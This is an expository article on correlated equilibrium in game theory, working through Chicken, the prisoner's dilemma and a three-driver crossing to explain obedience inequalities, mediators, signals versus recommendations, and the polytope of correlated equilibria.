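# Correlated equilibrium in multi-player games, and correlated regret as a measure of how close a distribution comes to one

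## Games, independent choice and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several players each make a choice and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Its best-known idea is the Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently and none could do better by changing only their own choice. Correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops the requirement that players choose independently. A mediator (a person or a device) draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a publicly known probability distribution and privately recommends to each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by disobeying while the others obey. Correlated regret is the most that any player could gain on average by deciding, after seeing each recommendation,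 whether to follow it or take a different action.

All of this builds on the theory of independent play, which the mathematician John Nash worked out around 1950.

### Players, actions and payoffs

The basic model in game theory, the normal-form game, has players numbered 1 to n. Each player i has a finite set Aᵢ of actions and a payoff function uᵢ. An action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains one action for each player, and uᵢ(a) is the number that player i receives when the players choose a. Nobody sees the others' choices before making their own. Since the payoff depends on the whole profile, a player usually cannot tell which of their actions is best without some idea of what the others will do.

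The numbers measure how much a player likes an outcome, which need not depend on money or selfishness. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, point out that a "self-interested" player may like it when good things happen to other people; the word only means that players act on their own ranking of outcomes. Money is also a poor measure because it leaves out attitudes to risk. Most people would take a guaranteed 999,999 dollars over an even chance of two million or nothing, although the gamble has the slightly higher average. Payoffs already account for such attitudes, so a player who faces uncertainty maximizes the expected payoff, which is the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability.

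The unit in which payoffs are measured is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten, or adding a constant to them, does not change that player's choices. But the multiplication makes every gain ten times as large, so a gain of 0.1 means little until one knows the range of the payoffs.

### The game of Chicken

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses a two-player game called Chicken with the payoffs below. One player, Row, picks top or bottom, and the other, Column, picks left or right. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

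| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) describes two drivers who approach an intersection from different roads and can each stop or go. In the payoff table, the top row and left column are "stop", and the bottom row and right column are "go". A driver gets 7 for going while the other stops, 6 if both stop, 2 for stopping while the other goes, and 0 if both go and crash.

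Puelma Touzel classifies games of this form by whether they contain two temptations, greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to exploit a player who yields. It is present in Chicken because, when the other player stops, going gives 7 and stopping gives 6. Fear is the temptation to be aggressive in case the other player is too. It is absent in Chicken because, when the other player goes, stopping gives 2 and going gives 0. The better action in Chicken is therefore to go if the other player stops and to stop if the other player goes. In the prisoner's dilemma both temptations are present, so the aggressive action is better whatever the other player does.

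### Mixed strategies and best responses

A player may also randomize. A mixed strategy pᵢ assigns a probability to each of player i's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. When the players randomize independently, the probability of an action profile is the product of the individual probabilities, so player i's expected payoff is

uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σₐ p₁(a₁) × p₂(a₂) × … × pₙ(aₙ) × uᵢ(a),

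where the sum runs over all action profiles a. If both drivers in Chicken toss their own fair coin, each cell has probability 1/4 and each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7 + 0)/4 = 3.75.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff obtainable against the others' strategies. For Row the calculation takes one line. Suppose Column plays left with probability q. Then

- top pays Row 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q;
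- bottom pays Row 7q + 0(1 − q) = 7q.

Row's expected payoffs from top and bottom are equal when 3q = 2, so q = 2/3. Row's only best response is top if Column yields with probability below 2/3, and bottom if the probability is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, Row is indifferent, and every mixture of top and bottom is a best response. Because the game is symmetric, Column has the same threshold for Row's probability of playing top.

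The payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of the actions in it, so it can never exceed the payoff of the best pure action. A mixture is therefore a best response only if every action in it is a best response.

### Nash equilibrium, and the three equilibria of Chicken

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. In symbols, for every player i and every action b in Aᵢ,

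uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ),

where p₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Checking pure deviations b is enough, for the reason just given about averages. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, described such a list as one that counters itself. His fuller treatment, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, made the setting explicit: each participant acts independently, and the players neither collaborate nor communicate.

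Chicken has exactly three equilibria, which follow from the threshold of 2/3. If Row plays top for certain, Column's best response is right, and Row's best response to right is top, so (top, right) is an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 7). If Row plays bottom for certain, the same argument gives (bottom, left), with payoffs (7, 2). In the third equilibrium, both players mix. Row is willing to mix only if Column plays left with probability exactly 2/3, and Column is then mixing too, which he is willing to do only if Row plays top with probability exactly 2/3.

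In the mixed equilibrium, the probability that both drivers stop is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, each of the two cells where one driver yields has probability 2/9, and the crash has probability 1/9. Each player's expected payoff is 2 + 4 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Both would prefer the 6 they would get from (top, left), but that cell is not an equilibrium, because a driver gets 7 by going when the other is sure to stop.

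In the mixed equilibrium, Column's probability of stopping, 2/3, depends on Row's payoffs, because it must make Row indifferent between stopping and going. The probabilities therefore don't measure how cautious each driver feels. If a crash were worse for Row, so that her payoff in (bottom, right) fell from 0 to −4 while Column's payoffs stayed the same, q would rise to 6/7. Row would still stop with probability 2/3, and her expected payoff would rise to 38/7, about 5.43, even though one of her outcomes became worse.

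Shoham and Leyton-Brown give several interpretations of the probabilities in a mixed strategy. The mathematics is the same under each. A player may really randomize, as a footballer might when choosing a side for a penalty kick. Alternatively, each player may make a definite choice, and the mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about it. The probability of an action can also be its long-run frequency when the same people play the game many times, or the share of people who use it when members of a large population meet at random.

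Whether a profile is an equilibrium also depends on every action available to a player, including ones that nobody uses. Aumann's 1974 paper embedded the Chicken payoffs in a larger game with a third action for each player, which Forges and Ray (2024) reproduce in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*. When Column plays right, Row gets 3 from her new action but only 2 from top, and Column has a matching improvement when Row plays bottom, so both lopsided equilibria disappear. The mixed one survives with its payoff of 14/3, because the new action pays only 1 when the other player mixes the two original actions in the old proportions. The larger game also gains two equilibria, a pure one that pays each player 4 and a mixed one that pays each player 56/23, about 2.43.

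### Existence and multiplicity

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. His 1951 proof uses an adjustment rule. Given a strategy for each player, the rule adds to each action's probability the amount its player would gain by switching to it entirely, counting losses as zero, and then rescales so that each player's probabilities sum to one. In Chicken, two drivers who toss fair coins expect 3.75 each. Switching to top would give 4, a gain of 0.25, and switching to bottom would give 3.5, which counts as no gain. The rule therefore raises the probability of top from 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6, which is closer to the equilibrium value of 2/3.

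At an equilibrium, no action has a positive gain, so the rule leaves the list unchanged. Conversely, any list that the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. Each player's mixture includes some action that does no better than the mixture as a whole, so that action's gain is zero. If any other action of that player had a positive gain, the rescaling would shrink the first action's share and the list would change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list unchanged, so an equilibrium exists.

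The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is easy to find or unique. Finding one can be very hard; *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) cites the result that the problem is PPAD-complete, which places it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Nash observed in 1950 that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but that in other games it can differ. In Chicken, Row's equilibrium payoff is 2, 14/3 or 7, and the definition of equilibrium offers no way to choose among them. Aumann thought there was a deeper problem. Row has reason to play her part only if she expects Column to play his, and he has reason to play his only if he expects her to play hers. Aumann compared this to a circular argument.

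### Product distributions and joint distributions

Any way the two drivers in Chicken might behave, including each equilibrium, gives a probability distribution over the four cells of the table. Some of these distributions cannot arise if the drivers choose independently.

A joint distribution is any assignment of probabilities to the action profiles that sums to one. A product distribution is a joint distribution that arises when the players randomize independently, so that

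P(a) = p₁(a₁) × p₂(a₂) × … × pₙ(aₙ)

for every profile a. Every Nash equilibrium induces a product distribution, as *Correlated optimin* (2026) spells out. The notation for the two kinds of object is confusingly similar. Barakat (2025), in *Introduction to Normal-Form Games and Nash Equilibria*, writes Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions over a set X. Independent play then selects one element from each of Δ(A₁), …, Δ(Aₙ), whereas a joint distribution is a single element of Δ(A₁ × … × Aₙ). The second set is larger.

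Three distributions over the cells of Chicken make the difference concrete:

| | Two separate fair coins | Mixed Nash equilibrium | One shared fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left (both stop) | 1/4 | 4/9 | 0 |
| top, right | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| bottom, left | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| bottom, right (crash) | 1/4 | 1/9 | 0 |
| expected payoff to each player | 3.75 | 4.67 | 4.5 |

In the last column both drivers watch the same coin and play (top, right) on heads and (bottom, left) on tails. No pair of independent strategies produces this distribution. Suppose Row played top with probability p and Column independently played left with probability q. The cell (top, left) has probability zero, so pq = 0, and therefore p = 0 or q = 0. But if p = 0, then (top, right) has probability zero instead of 1/2, and if q = 0, the same is true of (bottom, left).

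In both the first column and the last, each driver stops half the time, so the columns differ only in how the two drivers' choices are correlated. Puelma Touzel notes that when two players have two actions each, three numbers determine a joint distribution: how often one player takes the first action, how often the other does, and the correlation between them. The correlation is zero when the drivers choose independently, and −1 under the shared coin, because one driver stops exactly when the other goes.

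The shared coin is an even mixture of two Nash equilibria, (top, right) and (bottom, left), but it is not a Nash equilibrium because it is not a product distribution. It rules out both the crash and the cell where both drivers stop, (top, left), so it gives each driver a slightly lower payoff than the mixed equilibrium does. A distribution with some weight on (top, left) and none on the crash would give the drivers a higher payoff than the coin, if they followed it.

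A second game in Aumann's paper shows that this condition can rule out a plan that would benefit both players. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of (2, 2) for (top, left), (0, 6) for (top, right), (6, 0) for (bottom, left) and (1, 1) for (bottom, right). If both players watch one fair coin and play (top, right) on heads and (bottom, left) on tails, each expects 3. If they play independently and use the same mixture, each can expect at most 7/3. But on heads Row would get 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so she will not follow the plan. Column has the same reason to deviate on tails.

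A shared signal lets players produce joint distributions that they could not produce by choosing independently, but self-interested players could not sustain all of them. Which ones could they sustain if each player knows the distribution, learns only their own part of the draw and is free to choose a different action?

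## Correlated equilibrium: recommendations that no player gains by disobeying

The players can sustain exactly those distributions that satisfy a finite list of inequalities. There is one inequality for each player, each action that the mediator might recommend to that player, and each alternative to it. The inequalities follow from the mediator's procedure, which has four steps:

1. Everyone learns the distribution P over action profiles. P is common knowledge: all the players know it, all know that the others know it, and so on.
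2. The mediator draws one profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) from P.
3. The mediator tells each player i the action aᵢ and nothing else.
4. The players choose their actions at the same time. Nobody has to take the recommended action, and the payoffs depend only on the actions that the players actually choose.

A recommendation therefore gives a player information as well as advice. The player conditions the public distribution on their own recommendation to form beliefs about what the others will do (Kline, Huang and Man, 2025, *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*).

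### The obedience inequalities

Suppose that everyone except player i obeys, and that player i has just heard the recommendation j. Write Pᵢ(j) for the total probability with which the mediator recommends j to player i. The probability that the others heard a₋ᵢ, given this recommendation, is then

P(a₋ᵢ | j) = P(j, a₋ᵢ) / Pᵢ(j).

Since the others obey, this is also the probability that they will play a₋ᵢ. Obeying is at least as good as switching to another action k if

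Σ P(a₋ᵢ | j) × uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ P(a₋ᵢ | j) × uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over everything the others might play. Only the payoffs change between the two sides, because switching does not alter what player i knows. Multiplying through by Pᵢ(j) cancels the denominator and leaves the obedience inequality:

Σ P(j, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

A distribution P over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions j and k, player i cannot raise their expected payoff by playing k whenever the recommendation drawn from P is j. Aumann derived inequalities from this condition in 1987. They are linear in the probabilities, so checking a given distribution takes only addition and multiplication.

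His definition is equivalent to the inequalities. It requires that no player gain from any rule that maps each recommendation to an action. The gain from a rule is a sum with one term per recommendation, and each term depends only on the action the rule prescribes after that recommendation. If a rule yields a gain overall, at least one term must be positive, so the player could gain by changing only the response to that recommendation. For a player with ten actions, checking 90 inequalities therefore covers all ten billion rules.

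If the mediator never recommends j to player i, all the probabilities in the inequality are zero and it holds trivially. Kline and colleagues point out that correlated equilibrium therefore doesn't restrict what players believe after an event of probability zero, which can allow odd plans. Suppose two players get 1 each at (top, left) and nothing in any other cell. Always recommending (bottom, right) is a correlated equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. Yet bottom and right never do better than top and left, and sometimes do worse. Kline and colleagues propose a stricter notion, correlated perfect equilibrium, which requires obedience to stay optimal along some sequence of slightly perturbed distributions that give every profile positive probability. The plan fails that test, because even a tiny chance that the other player plays top or left makes disobeying worthwhile.

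### Two correlated equilibria in Chicken

In Chicken, where top and left mean stopping and bottom and right mean going, each driver has two actions, so there are four inequalities. When Row hears "top", stopping costs her 1 if Column stops (6 instead of 7) and gains her 2 if he goes (2 instead of 0). The other three work the same way:

- Row obeys "top" if 2 × P(top, right) ≥ P(top, left).
- Row obeys "bottom" if P(bottom, left) ≥ 2 × P(bottom, right).
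- Column obeys "left" if 2 × P(bottom, left) ≥ P(top, left).
- Column obeys "right" if P(top, right) ≥ 2 × P(bottom, right).

So the probability that both drivers stop can be at most twice that of either outcome in which only one yields, and the probability of a crash can be at most half that of either such outcome. The mixed Nash equilibrium satisfies all four constraints with equality, with probability 4/9 that both stop, 2/9 for each outcome in which one yields, and 1/9 for a crash. Recommendations chosen by two separate fair coins are not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told to go would do better to stop.

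The shared coin from the previous section, which puts probability 1/2 on (top, right) and 1/2 on (bottom, left), is a correlated equilibrium. It works like a traffic light. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, and vice versa. Puelma Touzel models the light as an addition to the game that gives each driver an observation, which the driver reads as a suggested action.

Aumann's own example puts probability 1/3 on each cell except the crash. When Row hears "bottom", she knows that Column heard "left", so going gives her 7 and stopping gives her 6. When she hears "top", Column is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right", so stopping gives her an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. The table gives her comparisons under both distributions; Column's are the same by symmetry.

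| Distribution | Row hears | Probability | Payoff if she obeys | Payoff if she disobeys | Difference × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | top | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic light | bottom | 1/2 | 7 | 6 | 1/2 |
| One-third each | top | 2/3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1/3 |
| One-third each | bottom | 1/3 | 7 | 6 | 1/3 |

The last column gives the left-hand sides of Row's obedience inequalities, which are all positive. Under the one-third distribution, each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than the 4.5 from the traffic light or the 14/3 from the mixed equilibrium.

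### Why each player hears only their own part

Under the one-third distribution, both drivers stop in a third of all draws, although each would rather go if the other is sure to stop. They follow the recommendation because a driver told to stop cannot tell whether the other was told to stop or go.

Suppose the mediator instead announced the whole profile publicly. After hearing "(top, left)", Row would expect Column to stop, so she would go and get 7 instead of 6. Column would reason the same way about her, and if both acted on it they would crash. When everyone hears the whole profile, all players have reason to obey only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Public announcements therefore work for the traffic light but not for the one-third distribution.

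The plan fails if even one driver learns the other's recommendation. If Row can read Column's recommendation as well as her own, she goes whenever Column has heard "left". Her expected payoff rises from 5 to (7 + 2 + 7)/3 = 16/3, while Column's falls to (2 + 7 + 2)/3 = 11/3. Column can't gain by disobeying, even if he knows about the leak. He does best to stop when he hears "left", since Row is sure to go, and to go when he hears "right", since she is sure to stop.

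The inequalities also assume that each player hears their recommendation before acting and can then choose a different action. If players had to accept or reject the mediator's plan before hearing their recommendations, they would have fewer possible deviations, so more distributions would qualify. This weaker condition defines coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Three players

The definition is the same for any number of players. Suppose three drivers arrive at a crossing, and each can go or wait. A driver who waits gets 0, and a driver who goes alone gets 1. If two or more go, each of them gets −3.

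The mediator picks one of the three drivers at random and tells that driver to go and the other two to wait. The six obedience inequalities reduce to two by symmetry. A driver who hears "go" knows that both others are waiting, so the payoff is 1 for going and 0 for waiting. A driver who hears "wait" knows that exactly one of the others will go, but not which, so the payoff is 0 for waiting and −3 for going. Everyone obeys, there is never a crash, and each driver's expected payoff is 1/3.

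Compare the equilibrium in which the three drivers randomize independently and all go with the same probability q. Going succeeds only if both others wait, which happens with probability (1 − q)². The expected payoff from going is therefore

(1 − q)² − 3 × [1 − (1 − q)²] = 4(1 − q)² − 3.

A driver who mixes must be indifferent between going and waiting, which yields 0, so (1 − q)² = 3/4 and each driver goes with probability q ≈ 0.134. Nobody goes about 65 percent of the time, one driver goes alone about 30 percent, and two or more collide about 5 percent. Each driver's expected payoff is exactly 0 because the gains from crossing alone cancel the losses from collisions.

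In the drivers' game, the mediator could just as well name the chosen driver in public, since each of the three possible profiles is a Nash equilibrium. With three players, it can also matter who shares a signal with whom. In a game from Aumann's 1974 paper, player 1 picks top or bottom, player 2 picks left or right, and player 3 picks one of three payoff tables. In the middle table, each player gets 2 at (top, left) and at (bottom, right). In the first table, player 3 gets 3 at (top, left), and in the last he gets 3 at (bottom, right). In each of these two tables, one of the other players also gets 1 at (bottom, left). All other payoffs are zero.

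No Nash equilibrium of this game gives any player more than 1. A mediator can give everyone 2 by tossing a fair coin, telling players 1 and 2 to play (top, left) on heads and (bottom, right) on tails, and always telling player 3 to pick the middle table. Player 3 knows about the coin but does not see how it lands, so either of the other tables would pay him 3 only half the time, an average of 1.5 instead of 2. If he saw the coin, he would always pick the table that pays him 3 and leave the others with nothing, so players 1 and 2 have to share a signal that is hidden from him.

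### Arbitrary signals and plain recommendations

Aumann's original 1974 definition uses private information instead of recommendations. As Forges and Ray describe it, chance selects a state of the world, and each player receives some private information about the state before choosing an action. A strategy specifies an action for each piece of information the player might receive, and a correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game.

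In Aumann's example, a device selects A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. Row learns only whether the output was A, and goes if it was and stops otherwise. Column learns only whether the output was C, and goes if it was and stops otherwise. Outputs A, B and C therefore lead to (bottom, left), (top, left) and (top, right) respectively, which gives the one-third distribution.

Aumann introduced this device in the larger version of Chicken, where the traffic light fails because Row, on hearing "top", would know that Column is going and would switch to her third action. Under the A, B, C device she cannot be sure of this. Her third action pays 3 if he goes but 0 if he stops, so it averages 1.5, less than the 4 she gets from stopping. The one-third distribution remains an equilibrium in the larger game and pays each driver 5.

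In the 1987 definition, a player's only private information is their own recommended action. The two definitions still produce the same distributions over action profiles. Oyama (2023) gives a short proof of both directions in the lecture slides *Correlated Equilibrium*.

Suppose a distribution P satisfies the obedience inequalities. Let the state of the world be the action profile that the mediator draws from P, and let each player's private information be their own action in that profile. It is then an equilibrium of the enlarged game for every player to play the action they see, because the obedience inequalities are the conditions for this equilibrium.

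*From signals to recommendations.* Take any system of private signals and any equilibrium of the enlarged game. Let π be the probability distribution of the signals, and let s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) be the actions that the others take after receiving the signals t₋ᵢ. Suppose that player i plays j after the signal t. As this is an equilibrium, switching to k after t does not pay, and multiplying by the probability of t gives

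Σ π(t, t₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(j, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' signals. Now add up these inequalities over all the signals t after which player i plays j. The others' signals matter to player i only through the actions they lead to, so the terms can be grouped by action. The total weight on a₋ᵢ is the probability that player i plays j while the others play a₋ᵢ, which is P(j, a₋ᵢ). The sum is therefore the obedience inequality for j and k. If players also randomize after their signals, the same argument works once each signal carries an additional weight, the probability with which it leads to j.

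If a player is willing to play j after each of several signals, the player is also willing to play j when told only that one of those signals has arrived. But splitting one signal into several finer ones can make a player unwilling to obey, as happened when Row learned Column's recommendation.

Merging signals preserves what the players do but can change what they believe when they do it. Suppose both drivers see a coin toss. If it lands heads, they follow the traffic light, and if it lands tails, each privately randomizes as in the mixed equilibrium. When Row stops after heads, she is sure that Column will go. When she stops after tails, she thinks that he will stop with probability 2/3, which leaves her indifferent between stopping and going. Now suppose that a mediator instead tells each driver only whether to stop or go, recommending each pair of actions as often as it occurred before.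 When told to stop, Row thinks that Column will stop with probability 8/21, or about 0.38, a belief that she never held before. Her expected payoff is then about 3.52 from stopping and 2.67 from going, so she is never indifferent when she stops.

Bach and Perea (2020), in *Two definitions of correlated equilibrium*, proved that this difference is general. The definitions agree before any signal arrives, but afterwards they can differ in the players' beliefs and in which choices are optimal. The recommendations-only version also requires a condition that Bach and Perea call "one theory per choice", which means that a player must have the same belief about the others whenever they make the same choice. Either definition works for studying how often each profile occurs, but the choice of definition matters for studying what players believe when they choose.

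Correlated equilibrium is usually attributed to Aumann's 1974 paper. According to Forges and Ray, his main aim there was to study what happens when players base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Probabilities that all players share were a special case. Forges and Ray trace the term "correlated equilibrium" to a 1974 article by Robert Rosenthal, who was looking for classes of games in which correlation improves on Nash equilibrium. The term had already appeared in the title of his June 1973 discussion paper, *Correlated Equilibria in Some Classes of Two-Person Games*.

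The equivalence between signals and recommendations does not appear in Aumann's 1974 paper. In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial called it a known result that was easy to check, and in 1987 Aumann credited a conversation with Lloyd Shapley a decade earlier with making it clear to him. He adopted the recommendations-only definition because it makes all the correlated equilibria of a game easier to calculate. The 1987 paper's best-known theorem, which derives correlated equilibrium from the players' rationality, relies on the same merging of signals. Roger Myerson's revelation principle of 1982 extends the reduction to settings where players also have private information to report.

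The reduction depends on the players knowing P. Giordano (2026), in *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, studies a mediator who discloses only some facts about the distribution, so the players must fill in the rest. In one example, two firms play a version of Chicken in which each can expand or stay small. An analyst always recommends "small" to both, but discloses only that the two never hear "expand" together. Firms that treat the remaining three profiles as equally likely will assign each a probability of one-third and obey. Each gets 5, while the best correlated equilibrium of that game gives each 14/3. With the drivers' payoffs, the same scheme would make both stop every time and give each 6. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who knew the true frequencies would go.

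Giordano finds that a mediator who can send any messages can use such partial disclosure to produce any distribution, provided that every profile in its support has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium and the payoffs are rational numbers. In Chicken, the mixed Nash equilibrium gives all four cells positive probability, so the mediator could make a crash certain. Limiting the messages to recommendations that players obey can rule out some of these distributions, so under partial disclosure recommendations can no longer replace all other signals. Which distributions remain possible depends on exactly how players fill in the missing facts.

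### Mediators that nobody appointed

Because any system of private signals reduces to recommendations, a correlated equilibrium does not require anyone to draw profiles or send messages. The 1974 definition has no mediator; one appears only when the signals are reduced to recommendations. Forges and Ray note that the mediator is easy to read as a metaphor. In the wider study of how information shapes behavior, *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) likewise distinguishes a literal reading, in which somebody chooses what the players learn, from a metaphorical one. It emphasizes the metaphorical reading, in which the imaginary designer is a device for working out every way that people might play under many different information structures.

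Ordinary road rules show how little is needed to correlate players' actions. Puelma Touzel mentions both traffic lights and the rule of yielding to the driver on the right. Which driver is on the right depends on the roads they happened to take, and both can see it, so their chance positions replace the coin.

The players need not observe the shared information together. Aumann imagines that players 1 and 2 went to the same business school, and that player 3 knows this but does not know what the school teaches. Player 3 expects the two to act alike but cannot guess how. From his point of view their actions are correlated, although they never communicate and may be acting independently.

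Players without such a shared background can sometimes create the correlation themselves by talking. According to *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025), a procedure Imre Bárány designed in 1992 achieves a correlated equilibrium through cheap talk (messages that do not directly affect payoffs), with no outside device to draw the profile.

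## What correlation adds to Nash equilibrium, and where it adds nothing

Independent randomization is a special case of following a mediator. Suppose the mediator draws each player's action separately, using mixed strategies p₁, …, pₙ. A recommendation then tells player i nothing about the others, and the obedience inequality for the actions j and k reduces to

pᵢ(j) × [uᵢ(j, p₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(k, p₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

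This holds for all j and k exactly when every action that player i uses with positive probability is a best response to p₋ᵢ, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. So every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and a correlated equilibrium that is a product distribution is a Nash equilibrium. Viossat's *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* describes this geometrically: the Nash equilibria are the intersection of the set of correlated equilibria with the set of product distributions.

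### Mixtures of Nash equilibria, and what lies beyond them

The obedience inequalities are linear, so any weighted average of two distributions that satisfy them also satisfies them. Every mixture of Nash equilibria is therefore a correlated equilibrium, as Aumann noted. The traffic light in Chicken is one such mixture.

Players need only a public signal to produce a mixture of Nash equilibria, with everyone playing the equilibrium that goes with the signal. Public announcements can sustain only Nash equilibria, so any correlated equilibrium outside the set of these mixtures, called the convex hull of the Nash equilibria, requires private information.

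The one-third distribution in Chicken lies outside the convex hull of the Nash equilibria. The three equilibria have payoffs (2, 7), (7, 2) and (14/3, 14/3), so no mixture of them gives the two drivers a total of more than 28/3, or about 9.33. The one-third distribution gives them 5 each, a total of 10.

In Chicken, each driver still prefers the Nash equilibrium that pays them 7 to the one-third distribution. In Aumann's larger game from 1974, where each player has a third action, every Nash equilibrium pays both players the same amount, at most 14/3. Both therefore prefer the one-third distribution, which pays each of them 5, to every Nash equilibrium and every mixture of them.

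Correlation can help even when there is only one Nash equilibrium. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, give an example that Aumann supplied:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 6, 6 |
| **B** | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **C** | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| **D** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (D, d), which pays 7 each. If the players randomized evenly and independently over their first three actions, they would land on a (0, 0) cell a third of the time and average 5, so each would rather switch to the safe action and get 6. A mediator can avoid the (0, 0) cells by picking at random, with equal probability, one of the six cells that pay 10 to one player and 5 to the other. When Row hears "A", Column is equally likely to have heard "b" or "c", so obeying pays her 7.5 on average.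 Switching to B would pay 5, to C 2.5 and to D 6. Obeying is also best after every other recommendation, and both players average 7.5.

### The shape of the set

The correlated equilibria of a finite game form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, because finitely many linear inequalities define the set. In Chicken the four probabilities add up to one, so three of them determine the fourth and the solid is three-dimensional. Solving the inequalities gives five corners:

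| Corner | Both stop | Only Row stops | Only Column stops | Crash | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (top, right) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 7 |
| (bottom, left) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67, 4.67 |
| Highest total payoff | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Lowest total payoff | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6, 3.6 |

The three Nash equilibria are the corners of a triangle that cuts through the middle of the solid, and their mixtures fill the triangle. The solid's other two corners lie on opposite sides of it. Private recommendations can thus leave the drivers better or worse off. At the corner with the lowest total payoff, the drivers never both stop and they crash a fifth of the time, yet neither can gain by disobeying.

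Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026), in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*, describe this shape, two pyramids joined at a triangular base, as one of only two possibilities for games with two players and two actions each. The other is a single point, as in the prisoner's dilemma. For larger games, they prove that if the polytope has fewer dimensions than the set of all distributions, deleting some actions leaves a smaller game whose polytope has the same shape and has the maximum number of dimensions for that game. Both results exclude borderline payoffs.

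A quantity that is linear in the probabilities, such as the total expected payoff, reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of correlated equilibria. Finding the best correlated equilibrium is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem with fast solution methods, although the list of probabilities becomes very long when there are many players. In Chicken, if there is no crash, the total is 9 plus 3 times the probability that both stop. The obedience inequalities limit that probability to 1/2, so the best total is 10.5. Aumann's one-third distribution gives a total of 10 because it puts weight 2/3 on the best corner and 1/3 on the traffic light.

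The Nash equilibria of Chicken are three isolated points, so a search for the best one cannot move gradually from one to another while staying in equilibrium. The condition for a product distribution is also nonlinear, because it multiplies the players' probabilities together. Draisma and colleagues cite a proof that computing a second Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

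A game's set of correlated equilibrium payoffs contains its set of Nash equilibrium payoffs, but the Nash set otherwise determines little about the correlated set. *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* (2009) proves that, for any finite union of rectangles and any polytope containing it, one can construct a two-player game whose set of Nash equilibrium payoffs is the union and whose set of correlated equilibrium payoffs is the polytope.

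### Three or more players who randomize

The mixed Nash equilibrium of Chicken is a corner of the polytope of correlated equilibria, so some linear objective ranks it above every other correlated equilibrium. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) proved in *Extreme Equilibria* that a regular Nash equilibrium is a corner if and only if at most two players randomize. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if it shifts only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. When three or more players randomize, no linear objective ranks a regular Nash equilibrium above every other correlated equilibrium.

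The crossing with three drivers shows why. A driver gets 1 for going alone, −3 for colliding and 0 for waiting. In the equilibrium where all three randomize, each driver is indifferent between going and waiting, so all six obedience inequalities hold with equality. The probabilities must also add up to one, which makes seven equations for the probabilities of eight action profiles. The distribution can therefore move slightly in some direction, or in the opposite direction, without giving anyone a reason to disobey, so it isn't a corner of the polytope.

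One end of such a line is a distribution in which the three drivers never all go at once. With probability 0.65 nobody goes, with probability 0.1 each driver goes alone, and with probability 1/60 each pair collides. At the other end, pairs never collide, but all three drivers do with probability 1/28. The Nash equilibrium is a mixture of the two, with about 93 percent of the weight on the first. A mediator who particularly wants to prevent three-car crashes can therefore do better than the Nash equilibrium.

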